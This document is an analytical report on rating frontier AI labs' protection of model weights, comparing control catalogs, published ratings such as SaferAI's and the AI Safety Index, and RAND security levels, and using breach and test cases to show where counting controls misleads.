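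FedRAMP proposed using the values with the assessor's findings to produce a maturity level for each of 16 security capabilities. Its example for the capability of managing trust in people who receive access combines AC-2 at 73 percent, separation of duties at 80 percent and least privilege at 100 percent. The result, 84 percent, is their simple average. The three controls count equally in the example's last step, even though the method was meant to find out which controls matter most.

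The Cloud Security Alliance's *FedRAMP Revision 5 Explained* reports that the scoring helped keep FedRAMP's additions to NIST's baselines to a minimum. For cloud providers, FedRAMP's low baseline has 156 controls (7 more than NIST's), its moderate baseline has 323 (36 more) and its high baseline has 410 (40 more). GovRAMP, a similar programme for state and local governments, uses protection values in its Security Snapshot scores and used ATT&CK to help select the 60 controls for its Core Status.

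The protection values also assumed particular settings for the blanks in the controls. Before scoring, the team collected common settings from agencies, compared them with FedRAMP's own, and adjusted them to guard against the most prevalent threats. In June 2026, FedRAMP announced that it would remove most of the settings it had assigned and let each provider choose and document its own. It had found that providers treated a required minimum as a target. If FedRAMP asked for a task every 30 days, a provider would promise to do it every 30 days, even if its commercial service did it daily.

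That change could make providers' documents more accurate and perhaps improve their security, but it weakens the link between a control number and its protection value. If the team scored a control assuming a 30-day interval, the control would keep the same value for a provider that chose 90 days, unless someone rescored it.

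## What published ratings say about the labs

Published ratings of frontier labs are based mostly on documents the labs wrote about themselves, whereas the Defense Department and FedRAMP base their scores on assessments of an organisation's actual systems.

A rating can measure what a lab promises in its policy, which controls it has in place, or how its defences performed under attack. A lab could promise to stop criminal gangs, have only half of the necessary controls working, and never have had a model stolen because no skilled attacker had tried. So a high rating for promises is weak evidence that the model weights are safe.

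### SaferAI's scores for promises

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies pledged to publish frameworks explaining how they would manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a study by the non-profit SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks published by then against 65 weighted criteria. The scores cover only what the frameworks promise, so a company gets no credit for practices that it describes elsewhere or doesn't publish.

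Five of the criteria deal with containment, the study's term for security that prevents the theft or escape of a model. Two concern thresholds and cover whether the company states, in words and in measurable terms, what its security must achieve at each level of dangerous capability. The other three concern security measures and cover whether the company defines them precisely, shows in advance that they are sufficient, and has outsiders verify this.

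| Company | Overall | Containment thresholds | Containment measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 30% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 5% | 40% |
| G42 | 24% | 45% | 34% |
| Meta | 21% | 38% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 63% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 49% |
| Amazon | 18% | 25% | 74% |
| xAI | 16% | 13% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 13% | 30% |
| Magic | 11% | 25% | 6% |
| Naver | 10% | 5% | 0% |
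| Cohere | 8% | 13% | 19% |

The overall score is a poor guide to security because the two containment columns make up only about 6 percent of it under the study's weights.

The companies also rank very differently across the containment columns. Google DeepMind has the highest score for thresholds because it refers to RAND's security levels and gives reasons for choosing them, but it describes few measures. Amazon spends nearly three pages on its measures, including the encryption standards it follows and the mathematical methods it uses to verify some of its protections, but is much less clear about what the measures must achieve. OpenAI describes the measures it requires for models in its "High" capability category, but declines to state how much security would be enough. Whether an analyst put Google DeepMind far ahead of Amazon or far behind it would depend on whether they cared more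 about goals or lists of measures.

No company scores above 50 percent for showing that its measures would be sufficient, or above 25 percent for outside verification. Readers of even the most detailed frameworks must therefore take it largely on trust that the measures would achieve their goals.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, and that companies may not keep their commitments. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without an accompanying report on its evaluations, although its framework had promised to share the results. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework for G42, an Emirati company that came third overall. Some low scores may reflect a difference in purpose. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, that NVIDIA and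 Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields of use instead of concentrating only on catastrophes.

### Citing RAND without adopting a level

Ten of the 12 companies score 0 percent for measurable containment thresholds. One of them cites RAND's report in its framework. Stelling and colleagues do not name the company in the passage about it, but they give it 13 percent for thresholds on safeguards against misuse, and only Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming, has that score.

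A company can cite RAND's report without committing to anything in it. To earn marks on this criterion, it has to attach a measurable security threshold to each capability threshold. Anthropic received 10 percent, and Google DeepMind received 50 percent because it paired RAND's security levels with specific capabilities.

Even Google DeepMind's 50 percent may be too high. RAND gives figures for the attacker's staff and budget but not for how likely a system at SL3 is to stop the attack, so a company that promises SL3 hasn't said how often its defences should succeed.

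### The AI Safety Index

The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, rates nine companies on more than their promises. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June from company documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each covering up to six areas according to their expertise.

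| Company | Grade | Score (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

None of these grades measures how well a company protects its weights. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess critical practices such as spending on cybersecurity to protect weights, because companies rarely disclose them. It looks instead at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models, such as whether a model could help someone carry out an attack. A lab could test its models thoroughly for hacking ability and still protect their weights poorly.

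The index is also not fully independent of SaferAI's study. To grade safety frameworks, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, though the institute's own reviewers decided the grades. Agreement between the two on a company's framework is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between fully independent ratings would be. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind overall, while the index puts Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta, probably because the index considers much more than written commitments.

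### An analyst's estimate of current security

Nevo, who led RAND's work on the security levels, gives an estimate for the whole industry in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* but does not assign a level to any lab. He writes that if US national security depended tomorrow on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would still be years away from being able to do so. He bases this estimate on his expertise and the companies' public commitments, not on published inspections or tests.

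He also judged versions of those commitments that may be out of date. Google DeepMind, for example, has since updated the framework he cites. His estimate is still useful evidence that labs were well short of SL5, but it doesn't show whether a particular lab was at SL1 or SL3.

Thiergart said in a May 2025 talk that weights still sometimes sat on researchers' own laptops. RAND's SL2 benchmark allows weights only on servers, so any lab where this happened fell short of SL2. But she was describing a general problem, and weights on laptops at one lab are no evidence that another lab kept them there.

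### Anthropic's security standard of 2025

Anthropic's earlier policies defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which set the protections required for models at each level of capability. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

Under version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard was to be highly protected against non-state attackers trying to steal weights. The standard did not cover states that target the company, or about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that could build new attacks around zero-days. To claim the standard, Anthropic had to work out which attackers might use which routes to its weights. It also had to align its security with established industry frameworks,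 so a standard defined by attackers still involved work based on lists of controls.

The standard also excluded some insiders. According to Anthropic's history of the policy (2026), the standard originally excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision. In the same month, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) announced that the company was applying ASL-3 for the first time, to its model Claude Opus 4.

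A lab that meets ASL-3 does not necessarily meet SL3, despite the shared number, because RAND intends SL3 to stop insiders as well as crime syndicates. A skilled engineer who takes a bribe is a central case for SL3, but ASL-3 might not cover it.

In October 2024, Anthropic also published 17 groups of security measures planned for ASL-3 and said that many were already in place. The measures include requiring several people to approve access to weights, planting fake weights as bait for intruders, and sweeping its offices for listening devices. The approval requirement resembles AC-3(2), NIST's control enhancement for dual authorization.

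The list is still not an assessment of controls. Anthropic called it non-binding and did not mark which measures were complete. It promised to "quickly deploy patches" but did not give a deadline, which SI-2 leaves each organization to set. An outsider could not calculate control coverage from the list because neither the number of controls in place nor the full set of requirements is public.

### Anthropic's policy of 2026

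Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It therefore says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

Anthropic mentions RAND's levels only in its recommendations. It suggests security roughly in line with SL4 for AI that could do the work of large research teams, and for AI that could significantly help attackers, such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts, to make new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. For its own research systems, Anthropic plans to finish ambitious security research projects and to log and analyse all critical development work, but it does not promise SL4.

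SL4 also falls short of part of Anthropic's goal. For AI that automates research, Anthropic recommends that theft of the weights should not make even teams backed by leading states significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. RAND designed SL4 to protect against only those states' routine operations, so a lab would need SL5 if one of them made the theft a top priority. Anthropic partly addresses this by excluding attackers bound by a credible industry-wide safety agreement and basing the required security on the strongest plausible attacker outside it. Without such an agreement, the strongest attacker would presumably be a leading state.

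In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists the company's goals, Anthropic says it hopes and expects its current security measures to keep its model weights highly protected against "most attackers". It also says it cannot guarantee how effective they will be against future attackers. "Most attackers" could include every amateur and criminal group but exclude the few states most able to steal a model.

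Anthropic's main security goal is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. The value of this goal depends on which improvements are left undone. The company says that security depends on the weakest link, which is a reason to worry about the remaining minority. On 19 October 2026, it added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platforms.

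Anthropic has also tested stricter isolation. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype isolated environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, listed the controls needed, and begun implementing them. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. Anthropic did not focus on physical security in the prototypes, so they are not evidence of protection against a state that can get people into the building.

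The roadmap reports one completed goal on red-teaming, which concerns misuse of a model through its normal interface. Anthropic compared an automated system with outside researchers who were trying to get past the company's filters on biological weapons, and the system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons. This result has no direct bearing on whether someone could steal a copy of the weights.

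### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and certifications

Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels to describe the attackers it plans for. Nevo reports that in version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind planned SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. SL2 does not cover attacks by crime syndicates, insiders or states. Stelling and colleagues quote Google DeepMind calling stronger security "recommended" for some capabilities, which is weaker than a commitment.

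Analysts disagree about how concrete OpenAI's security commitments are. Nevo writes that OpenAI commits to no concrete security measures, even for models that could make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Stelling and colleagues score OpenAI at 40 percent for containment measures and say that it describes the measures required for "High" capability in detail, including independent security audits. They find no such detail for its higher "Critical" category. They agree with Nevo that OpenAI has not stated which attackers its security should withstand.

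| Policy | Attackers it aims to stop | Attackers excluded or not addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 (May 2025) | Most non-state attackers | Targeted state operations, the best-resourced non-state groups, sophisticated insiders |
| Anthropic, roadmap (October 2026) | "Most attackers" | Not specified |
| Google DeepMind, framework 2.0 | Opportunistic professionals, for the mass-casualty capability Nevo cites | Crime syndicates, insiders and states |
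| OpenAI, framework assessed by SaferAI | Not specified | Not specified |
| G42 | Criminals, terrorists and state-sponsored groups, for some models | Not specified |

G42 makes the broadest promise in the table, to stop state-sponsored attackers. It scores 90 percent for stating its goals in words but only 10 percent for showing that its measures would achieve them.

Certifications could add outside evidence if they covered the right systems. In its 2024 plans, Anthropic described an approach to risk "aligned with" ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. That is the company's own description, whereas a certificate would mean an auditor had checked. Amazon's framework mentions a key management service certified under FIPS 140-2, a US standard for cryptographic equipment. That certificate covers the protection of encryption keys, but not who at Amazon may use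 them to unlock a model.

### Legal pressure to name attackers

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Stelling and colleagues, companies that sign it must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. Under the code, each company should set a security goal that specifies which attackers its measures are meant to stop. These attackers must include non-state outsiders and insiders, and any others the company expects given its models' capabilities.

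The code does not prescribe a RAND level, so its security goal works rather like a NIST control with a blank for each company to fill in. Two companies can both comply while preparing for different attackers. But the code does require each company to specify which attackers it is preparing for, which would be an improvement on a framework that specifies none.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of them. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The law gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but it may also encourage vague ones, because a regulator could more easily prove that a lab missed a two-day patching deadline than that its security was not "appropriate".

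### What outsiders cannot check

None of these ratings covers a lab's controls one by one, and none measures how a lab fared against an attempt to steal its weights. An outsider who relies on them cannot tell whether a lab requires two people to approve every copy of the weights, how many employees can access the weights, or how quickly the lab installs urgent patches. The outsider also cannot estimate the lab's score on RAND's SL3 list, because most of the 262 answers would be guesses.

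Labs have a reasonable argument for withholding some of this information. Anthropic says it redacts its roadmap to protect intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. A published list of missing controls would show attackers which weaknesses to target. The argument is weaker for an auditor's statement that a lab meets a named level, or for a list of controls that have been in place for years, because neither reveals a current weakness.

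Secrecy also protects less against insiders. Anthropic shares the unredacted roadmap with all its full-time employees, so a state that recruited one of them could read the parts withheld from the public.

Independent reviewers could see more than the public does, without publishing it. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic publishes regular risk reports and aims to have outside experts review them. It has also committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company and giving them more access to internal information than outside evaluators usually get. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support such access. If the evaluators' work covered the protection of weights, they could check unpublished controls.

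## What a count of controls leaves out

An independent evaluator working inside a lab could mark each of the 262 controls on RAND's SL3 list as present or absent. The total would not show how strong each control is, whether a thief could get around them, or whether several could fail for the same reason. It would cover only the systems the evaluator examined, and the lab might be tempted to work on whatever raises it fastest. People who favour control catalogs have replies to all of these objections, some of them good.

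### How strong each control is

RAND's 2024 benchmarks include keeping software up to date at every security level, but the suggested deadlines differ. At SL2, production systems, the machines that run a lab's services, get security updates within 21 days, and staff devices get them within seven. At SL3, critical updates are due within seven days on production systems and two days on staff devices. An assessor who records only that patching is "implemented" gives labs at both levels the same mark.

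Suppose attackers use every critical patch to find the flaw it repairs and have a working attack five days after the patch is released. A lab that installs the patch on day 21 is exposed for 16 days, and one that installs it on day seven is exposed for two. If vendors release 12 such patches a year and the periods of exposure never overlap, the slower lab is exposed for 192 days a year and the faster one for 24.

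Several other measures in the benchmarks also keep the same name while their strength changes.

| Measure | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching production systems | Up to a month | 21 days | 7 days for critical updates | As SL3 | As SL3 |
| Encrypting stored weights | 128-bit | 256-bit | As SL2 | As SL2 | As SL2 |
| Security team | Possibly one person | Qualified staff on call at all hours | At least two dozen people, or 5% of staff if that is more | About 100 people or more | As SL4 |
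| Limiting how much data leaves | None | None | Under 1% of the weights' size a year, where researchers run their own code | About 5% a year over all connections, enforced by hardware | 50 GB a month from an isolated network, after review |

In the last row, the SL4 control is stronger than the SL3 control even though its limit is looser, at 5 percent rather than 1 percent. The SL4 limit covers every continuous connection, and an attacker cannot change it by taking over the software. At SL5, several people must also review and approve anything that leaves the isolated network.

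An output limit can also weaken even if no one at the lab changes it. RAND's example for SL3 is a server that returns no more than 400 KB an hour, or about 3.5 GB a year. That is 0.35 percent of the weights of a 1 TB model, below the 1 percent limit.

But a thief may not need the whole file. RAND points out that models still perform decently when each weight takes up only four bits, so a thief could copy a coarser version. Many models also use only some of their parts on any one input, and a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities. The report therefore advises labs to assume that a model's useful size is at most a tenth of its stored size.

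If the useful version of the 1 TB model is 100 GB, the same server releases 3.5 percent of it a year, and the lab would have to cut the limit to about 114 KB an hour to get back under 1 percent. The control would still have value if it missed that target, because a thief would need more than 28 years to take the whole 100 GB at the original limit. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly over such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

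Some of the report's example figures are inconsistent. It suggests that each approved researcher could have a 1 GB monthly quota, with perhaps 50 accounts. If every account used its full quota, 600 GB would leave in a year, which is 60 percent of a 1 TB model and 60 times the suggested limit. The report also equates 400 KB an hour with about 100 bits per second, when it is closer to 890. A lab that copied the quotas into its security plan could truthfully say that it limited output, and an assessor who did not redo the arithmetic would accept that claim.

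The catalogs address this problem through tailoring. The lab's security plan should include the patching deadline and the output limit, and an overlay can update such values for a whole industry. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for use-specific, "updateable" standards, which suit a limit that has to fall whenever compression improves. NIST (2026) also plans to refine its AI overlays in response to feedback and to publish the final versions online in several data formats.

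This is a convincing defence of catalogs, but it does not justify simply counting controls. A rating that reported "critical patches within seven days" would show how quickly a lab patches, which a tick does not. Giving patching more weight in the total would not help, because the slow lab and the fast lab would both earn the extra points.

### One open route is enough

RAND's SL3 controls address 31 attack vectors. For illustration, assume that a lab blocks each vector with a probability of 0.98, that the vectors are independent of one another, and that a thief needs only one opening:

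**Chance of at least one opening = 1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47 percent**

If the lab blocks each vector 99 percent of the time, the chance falls to 27 percent, and at 95 percent it rises to 80 percent. Reducing it to 5 percent would require blocking each vector about 99.8 percent of the time, which allows roughly one failure in 600.

The 0.98 is an invented figure. It also doesn't mean 98 percent coverage, since a lab could have 98 percent of the controls and still block some attack vectors badly.

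The result depends heavily on the assumption that one opening is enough to steal the weights. That holds for some attacks, such as finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a badly protected server. But RAND's vectors also include attacks that only bring the intruder closer. An intruder with an employee's stolen password might be able to read internal documents but still need several more steps to reach the weights.

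Suppose instead that the thief has to get into the network, then reach the weights, then take them out, and that the 31 vectors are split 10, 10 and 11 across these stages. If each vector is still blocked 98 percent of the time, the chances of at least one opening at each stage are about 18, 18 and 20 percent, and the chance of an opening at all three is about 0.7 percent. The number of vectors and the quality of the defences haven't changed. The chance of theft falls from 47 percent to 0.7 percent because the thief now needs an opening at every stage instead of just one overall.

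Most real labs would fall somewhere between these cases. A few attack vectors, such as bribing someone who is allowed to copy the weights, skip most of the stages, while many others are each only one step in a longer attack.

The 47 percent could be too high for other reasons. An attacker may lack the skill or nerve to try all 31 vectors, and a failed attempt may alert the lab. Some vectors also tend to be open at the same time because they depend on the same weakness. If each is still open 2 percent of the time but the openings overlap, there is more time when none is open. The figure could also be too low, because a patient attacker can try again or use a method that no list includes.

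A defender of control lists can use the same calculation to show why coverage matters. If the lab in the first example left one of the 31 vectors without any control, so that it was open half the time, the overall chance of an opening would rise from 47 to 73 percent, even with excellent defences on the other 30. On this view, coverage is a necessary minimum, which seems right unless the lab has dealt with the missing control in some other way.

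Lists organised by type of work may also help against attacks that nobody has foreseen. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that broad categories such as insider security and organisational governance provide resilience against several known and unknown risks at once. It recommends that NIST or the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agree on the most important categories for AI developers and write a detailed catalog of controls for those categories.

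A programme for spotting disloyal employees, for example, might catch someone bribed by a criminal group, someone blackmailed by a state, and someone with a motive that no analyst had thought of. A catalog of past attacks would be less likely to prompt a lab to prepare for the third person.

### Defences that fail together

A measure that blocks many attacks can expose a lab to all of them when it fails. If the head of the insider-threat programme were stealing the weights, the lab could lose its protection against bribery, blackmail and planted job applicants at the same time.

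RAND's 2024 benchmarks are meant to limit such failures with independent security layers, each of which the security team believes would hold even if an attacker had completely defeated all the others. The benchmarks call for two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The number rises with the attacker's supply of zero-days. A criminal group might occasionally have one that gets it through a single layer, whereas the most capable states can produce them quickly.

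To see what extra layers can achieve, take an invented case in which each layer fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the chance that all *n* layers fail is 0.1ⁿ. Now add a common cause, with a probability of 1 percent, that defeats every layer at once:

**Chance that all layers fail = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1ⁿ**

| Level | Layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a 1% common cause |
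|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | 2 | 1% | 1.99% |
| SL4 | 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| SL5 | 8 | 0.000001% | 1.000001% |

Going from four layers to eight makes total failure 10,000 times less likely if the layers are independent, but it makes almost no difference if they share the common cause. In that case, the lab would do better to spend the money on finding and removing that cause.

The common cause could be an administrator with authority over every layer, a login service that all of them use, or a piece of software. For example, OpenSSL is a widely used program for encrypting internet traffic, and RAND notes that people had reported 21 high-severity flaws in it over about nine years. If several layers relied on OpenSSL, one new high-severity flaw might weaken all of them.

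Layers that one person can switch off are not independent by RAND's definition. But the definition relies on the security team's belief, which may be wrong. Counting controls makes this worse by treating the whole arrangement as one item among dozens. A lab with eight layers that share a login service would score higher on this item than a lab with seven that share nothing, although the second lab is probably safer.

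The defenders can point to assessment procedures. RAND says that reviews of a lab's security, including red-team attacks, should test each layer separately and count the failure of any layer as a failure of the whole system's security. This is much stricter than counting controls. In the invented case above, if a test were as demanding as a real attack, four independent layers would all pass only about 66 percent of the time, and eight about 43 percent, so the lab would soon learn that its layers were weak.

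Testing each layer separately is less likely to reveal dependencies that the layers share. Each of the eight might withstand a month of attacks even though all of them depend on one administrator whom nobody has tried to bribe. An assessor would need to trace the people, software and suppliers behind each layer and look for any that recur. NIST's assessment methods allow for this work, but the organisation chooses its depth.

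### Copies and ideas outside the count

A coverage figure applies to a particular system, but the weights may also be stored elsewhere. RAND's SL2 benchmark allows for several untracked copies on a lab's internal network, such as one that researchers made on another server for an experiment. All these copies must meet the security requirements, and the lab must either prevent copies that don't or search for them regularly. At SL3, the weights may be stored in only a few centrally managed places, and researchers cannot simply make another copy.

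Suppose a lab has five copies of a model. Four are on a cluster with all 262 controls in place, and the fifth is on a server someone set up for a test, with 131. An assessor who knows only about the cluster would report 100 percent coverage. Averaging over all five copies would give 90 percent, which still sounds reassuring. But a thief who found the fifth copy could steal the same model while facing only half the controls.

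RAND considered five settings in which a lab has to protect a model:

- training
- research on the trained model
- use inside the lab
- the service that the lab offers to the public
- installations where another organisation runs the model itself

A score for the training cluster covers one of the five. The last is especially easy to leave out, because the copy is in a customer's building and the customer's staff look after it.

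SP 800-53 already addresses much of this problem with CM-12, information location, which requires an organisation to document where it keeps specified information, which components process it, and who has access. A lab could specify its model weights as that information, and an assessor could then ask for the document before deciding which systems to score. This works well for copies the lab knows about, but the lab still has to search for others, and the assessor has to check that the search would have found them.

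Someone can also obtain much of a model's ability without access to any copy of it, through distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a more capable one. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distill, even if they make distillation much more expensive or the resulting models much worse, and that governments might need broader policy tools. A lab could score perfectly on protecting its stored weights and still be exposed to distillation.

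Algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to build, are even harder to capture in a score. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* reports that, for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival who learned a lab's latest methods could therefore save a great deal of hardware and time without stealing any model weights.

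An insight may be in code, documents and messages as well as in the memories of the people who worked on it. It can leak through a conversation or a screen that a visitor sees. The study's experts rated human intelligence threats and the exploitation of weaknesses in a lab's staff and procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. By contrast, the 2024 report gave bribery as a way to steal weights the lowest possible score for the two weakest classes. Part of the difference is probably that employees can reveal insights without being bribed, for example by describing a new method at a conference.

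RAND defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, based on the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights. The main principle is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information, people and systems so that few employees know a whole method. Compartmentalisation becomes stricter from ISL2 upwards.

| Level | What it involves |
|---|---|
| ISL1 and ISL2 | Good ordinary practice, with little extra burden |
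| ISL3 | Formal classification of information, an insider threat programme, divided networks, checks on suppliers |
| ISL4 and ISL5 | Measures such as shielded and separate facilities, vetting to government standards, limits on researchers' travel and communication |

The insight levels add to the weight levels. To protect an insight, a lab first has to protect the models that use it, partly because the weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. It then adds measures for the insight itself. A lab may choose different levels for its weights and its insights. In one of the report's examples, an organisation aims for level 4 on weights and level 2 on insights because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

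Describing that organisation simply as "SL4" would give a false impression of how well it guarded its research. A defender of lists could reasonably reply that a rating doesn't have to cover everything, as long as its scope is stated. With the two sets of levels, an analyst can meet that condition by reporting both, whereas merging them into one number would hide the weaker one.

Protecting insights at the upper levels would reduce a lab's productivity more than protecting weights, according to RAND, because the restrictions have to cover conversations and everyday documents. Some measures might require government help. A lab seeking a higher combined score would therefore have a reason to better protect its weights first, whether or not they were in greater danger.

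### Working towards the count

Any score that matters to a lab can change how the lab spends its time. Imagine a security team that has 250 of the 262 SL3 controls in place and 1,000 hours for the rest. Eleven of the missing controls are easy and would take 80 hours each. The twelfth is a restricted interface that would stop researchers from copying the weights, and it would take all 1,000 hours. If the team does the 11 easy ones, coverage rises from 95 to 99.6 percent. If it builds the interface, coverage reaches only 95.8 percent, even though this may be the control that would actually prevent a theft. (The hours are invented.)

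*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, is the classic analysis of this problem. In its model, an employer pays someone to do several tasks but can measure only some of them well. Strong rewards for the measurable tasks draw effort away from the others, and if the neglected tasks matter enough, the employer does better with weaker rewards or a fixed wage. The result is mathematical and does not concern computer security, so it shows how a count could mislead a lab but not how often this happens.

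Evidence from security itself is weaker. FedRAMP found that cloud providers treated required minimums as targets, but this finding is about what the providers wrote in their documents and does not show that they became less secure.

RAND's 2024 report places its own benchmarks closer to the prescriptive kind of framework, despite its warning about an "overly prescriptive framework". The benchmarks also contain items that could attract a team looking for easy points. One is the honeypot, such as a fake copy of the weights that triggers an alarm when someone opens it. The report includes honeypots at SL3 but notes that many experts believe they do not work. It also describes its AI-specific measures, such as training a model on examples of known attacks, as less reliable than most of the others. A plain count gives each of these the same weight as the restricted interface.

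Weighting the controls could help, but modest weights may not be enough. If the interface were worth five points and each easy control one, as under the Defense Department's scale for contractors, the team would still earn more points from the 11 easy controls. The department's pass mark works better because contractors generally cannot postpone a requirement worth more than one point. Under a similar rule, the lab could not reach SL3 until it had built the interface, however many other controls it had added. Whoever designs the scheme would still have to identify correctly which controls should not be postponed, and RAND's experts disagreed about which measures mattered most.

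A list of controls can also include measures that change who makes decisions. At SL4, the 2024 benchmark gives the security team a veto over decisions about networks, products and the workplace that might weaken security, even commercially important ones. It requires the team to have this power in practice as well as on paper. An assessor can find the written policy quickly, but to confirm that the veto works in practice, they would have to look for occasions when the team refused something important and the company accepted the refusal.

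The incentives also depend on who uses the score and what consequences it has. A lab's managers could use the same list of 262 controls to find their weakest points or to get a certificate as cheaply as possible. In the second case, an assessor should expect the last few missing controls to be the hardest to implement.

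## Evidence on whether meeting control requirements keeps attackers out

The best evidence on how well control lists work comes from organisations other than AI labs, including a cloud provider, US weapon programmes, and bodies that handle tax records, card payments and electricity.

A control can fail in three ways. If the requirements never included it, the list needs improving. If the organisation adopted it but didn't carry it out, the assessor needs to be stricter. If an attacker defeated it while it was working, the organisation needed stronger protection than a mark on a checklist could show.

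### The stolen Microsoft key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals who used Microsoft's cloud. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of US officials and private experts, interviewed 20 organisations, and Microsoft cooperated fully.

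The hackers had one of the secret keys that Microsoft used to sign the digital tokens proving that a user had logged in, so they could forge tokens. Microsoft had created this key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how its software checked tokens let the forged ones work for business and government mailboxes too. The hackers could therefore get into almost any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service.

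Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but delayed. It replaced consumer keys by hand, and stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after a major outage linked to that process. It had no alert telling staff that an old key was still active. It also kept no record of issued tokens for its systems to check. Such a record would have exposed the forgeries. Google had reworked its login system to rely on such records wherever possible after a 2009 attack by a group with links to the same hackers.

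Microsoft says an outside assessor examined Office 365 at FedRAMP's moderate level, and that the resulting authorisation covered government plans that included Exchange Online. It also lists a FedRAMP High authorisation for the public US regions of Azure, its general cloud platform. Microsoft gives no date for either authorisation, so it's unclear from these statements which were in force in May 2023. An assessment of the government service might also not have covered the consumer key system, which Microsoft ran separately.

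The Cyber Safety Review Board found that federal requirements did not consistently include sound practices for managing keys or issuing tokens. A provider could comply and still make some of Microsoft's mistakes. SP 800-53 has a control on managing keys, SC-12, but the organisation must supply many of the details, as it must supply the patching deadline in SI-2. The Board asked NIST to add its technical recommendations to the catalog where appropriate, and asked FedRAMP to create a process for special reviews of approved services.

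All three kinds of failure appear in this case. The federal requirements did not consistently call for safeguards such as a record of issued tokens. Microsoft planned to retire the key but did not do so. The hackers also got through a working barrier between consumer and business accounts by using a flaw that Microsoft did not know about.

Nobody knows which control failed when the hackers stole the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. It suspects a connection with a 2021 intrusion, in which the same group got in through the device of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought. It has no specific evidence of this connection, and it lacked the logs that could have shown how the key was stolen.

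The theft of the signing key is the part of the case most like the theft of an AI lab's model weights. The comparison is imperfect because the key is so small that a cap on outgoing data would do almost nothing to protect it.

The case also provides little evidence about how well FedRAMP's controls work against criminals. The attacker was an advanced persistent threat, and NIST does not claim that its baselines address such threats.

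### Weapon systems under test

Public breaches are a biased sample because they leave out failed attacks. Tests have less of this problem, since testers report what happened whether or not they got in. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined Defense Department tests from 2012 to 2017. Nearly all the major weapon programmes tested in those years had flaws that could let an attacker compromise the weapon's mission.

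The testers mostly used simple methods. Two people got into one system within an hour and took full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, and several looked up default passwords online that nobody had changed. One team downloaded 100 gigabytes of data. By RAND's rule of thumb, that could be enough to hold a useful version of a one-terabyte model.

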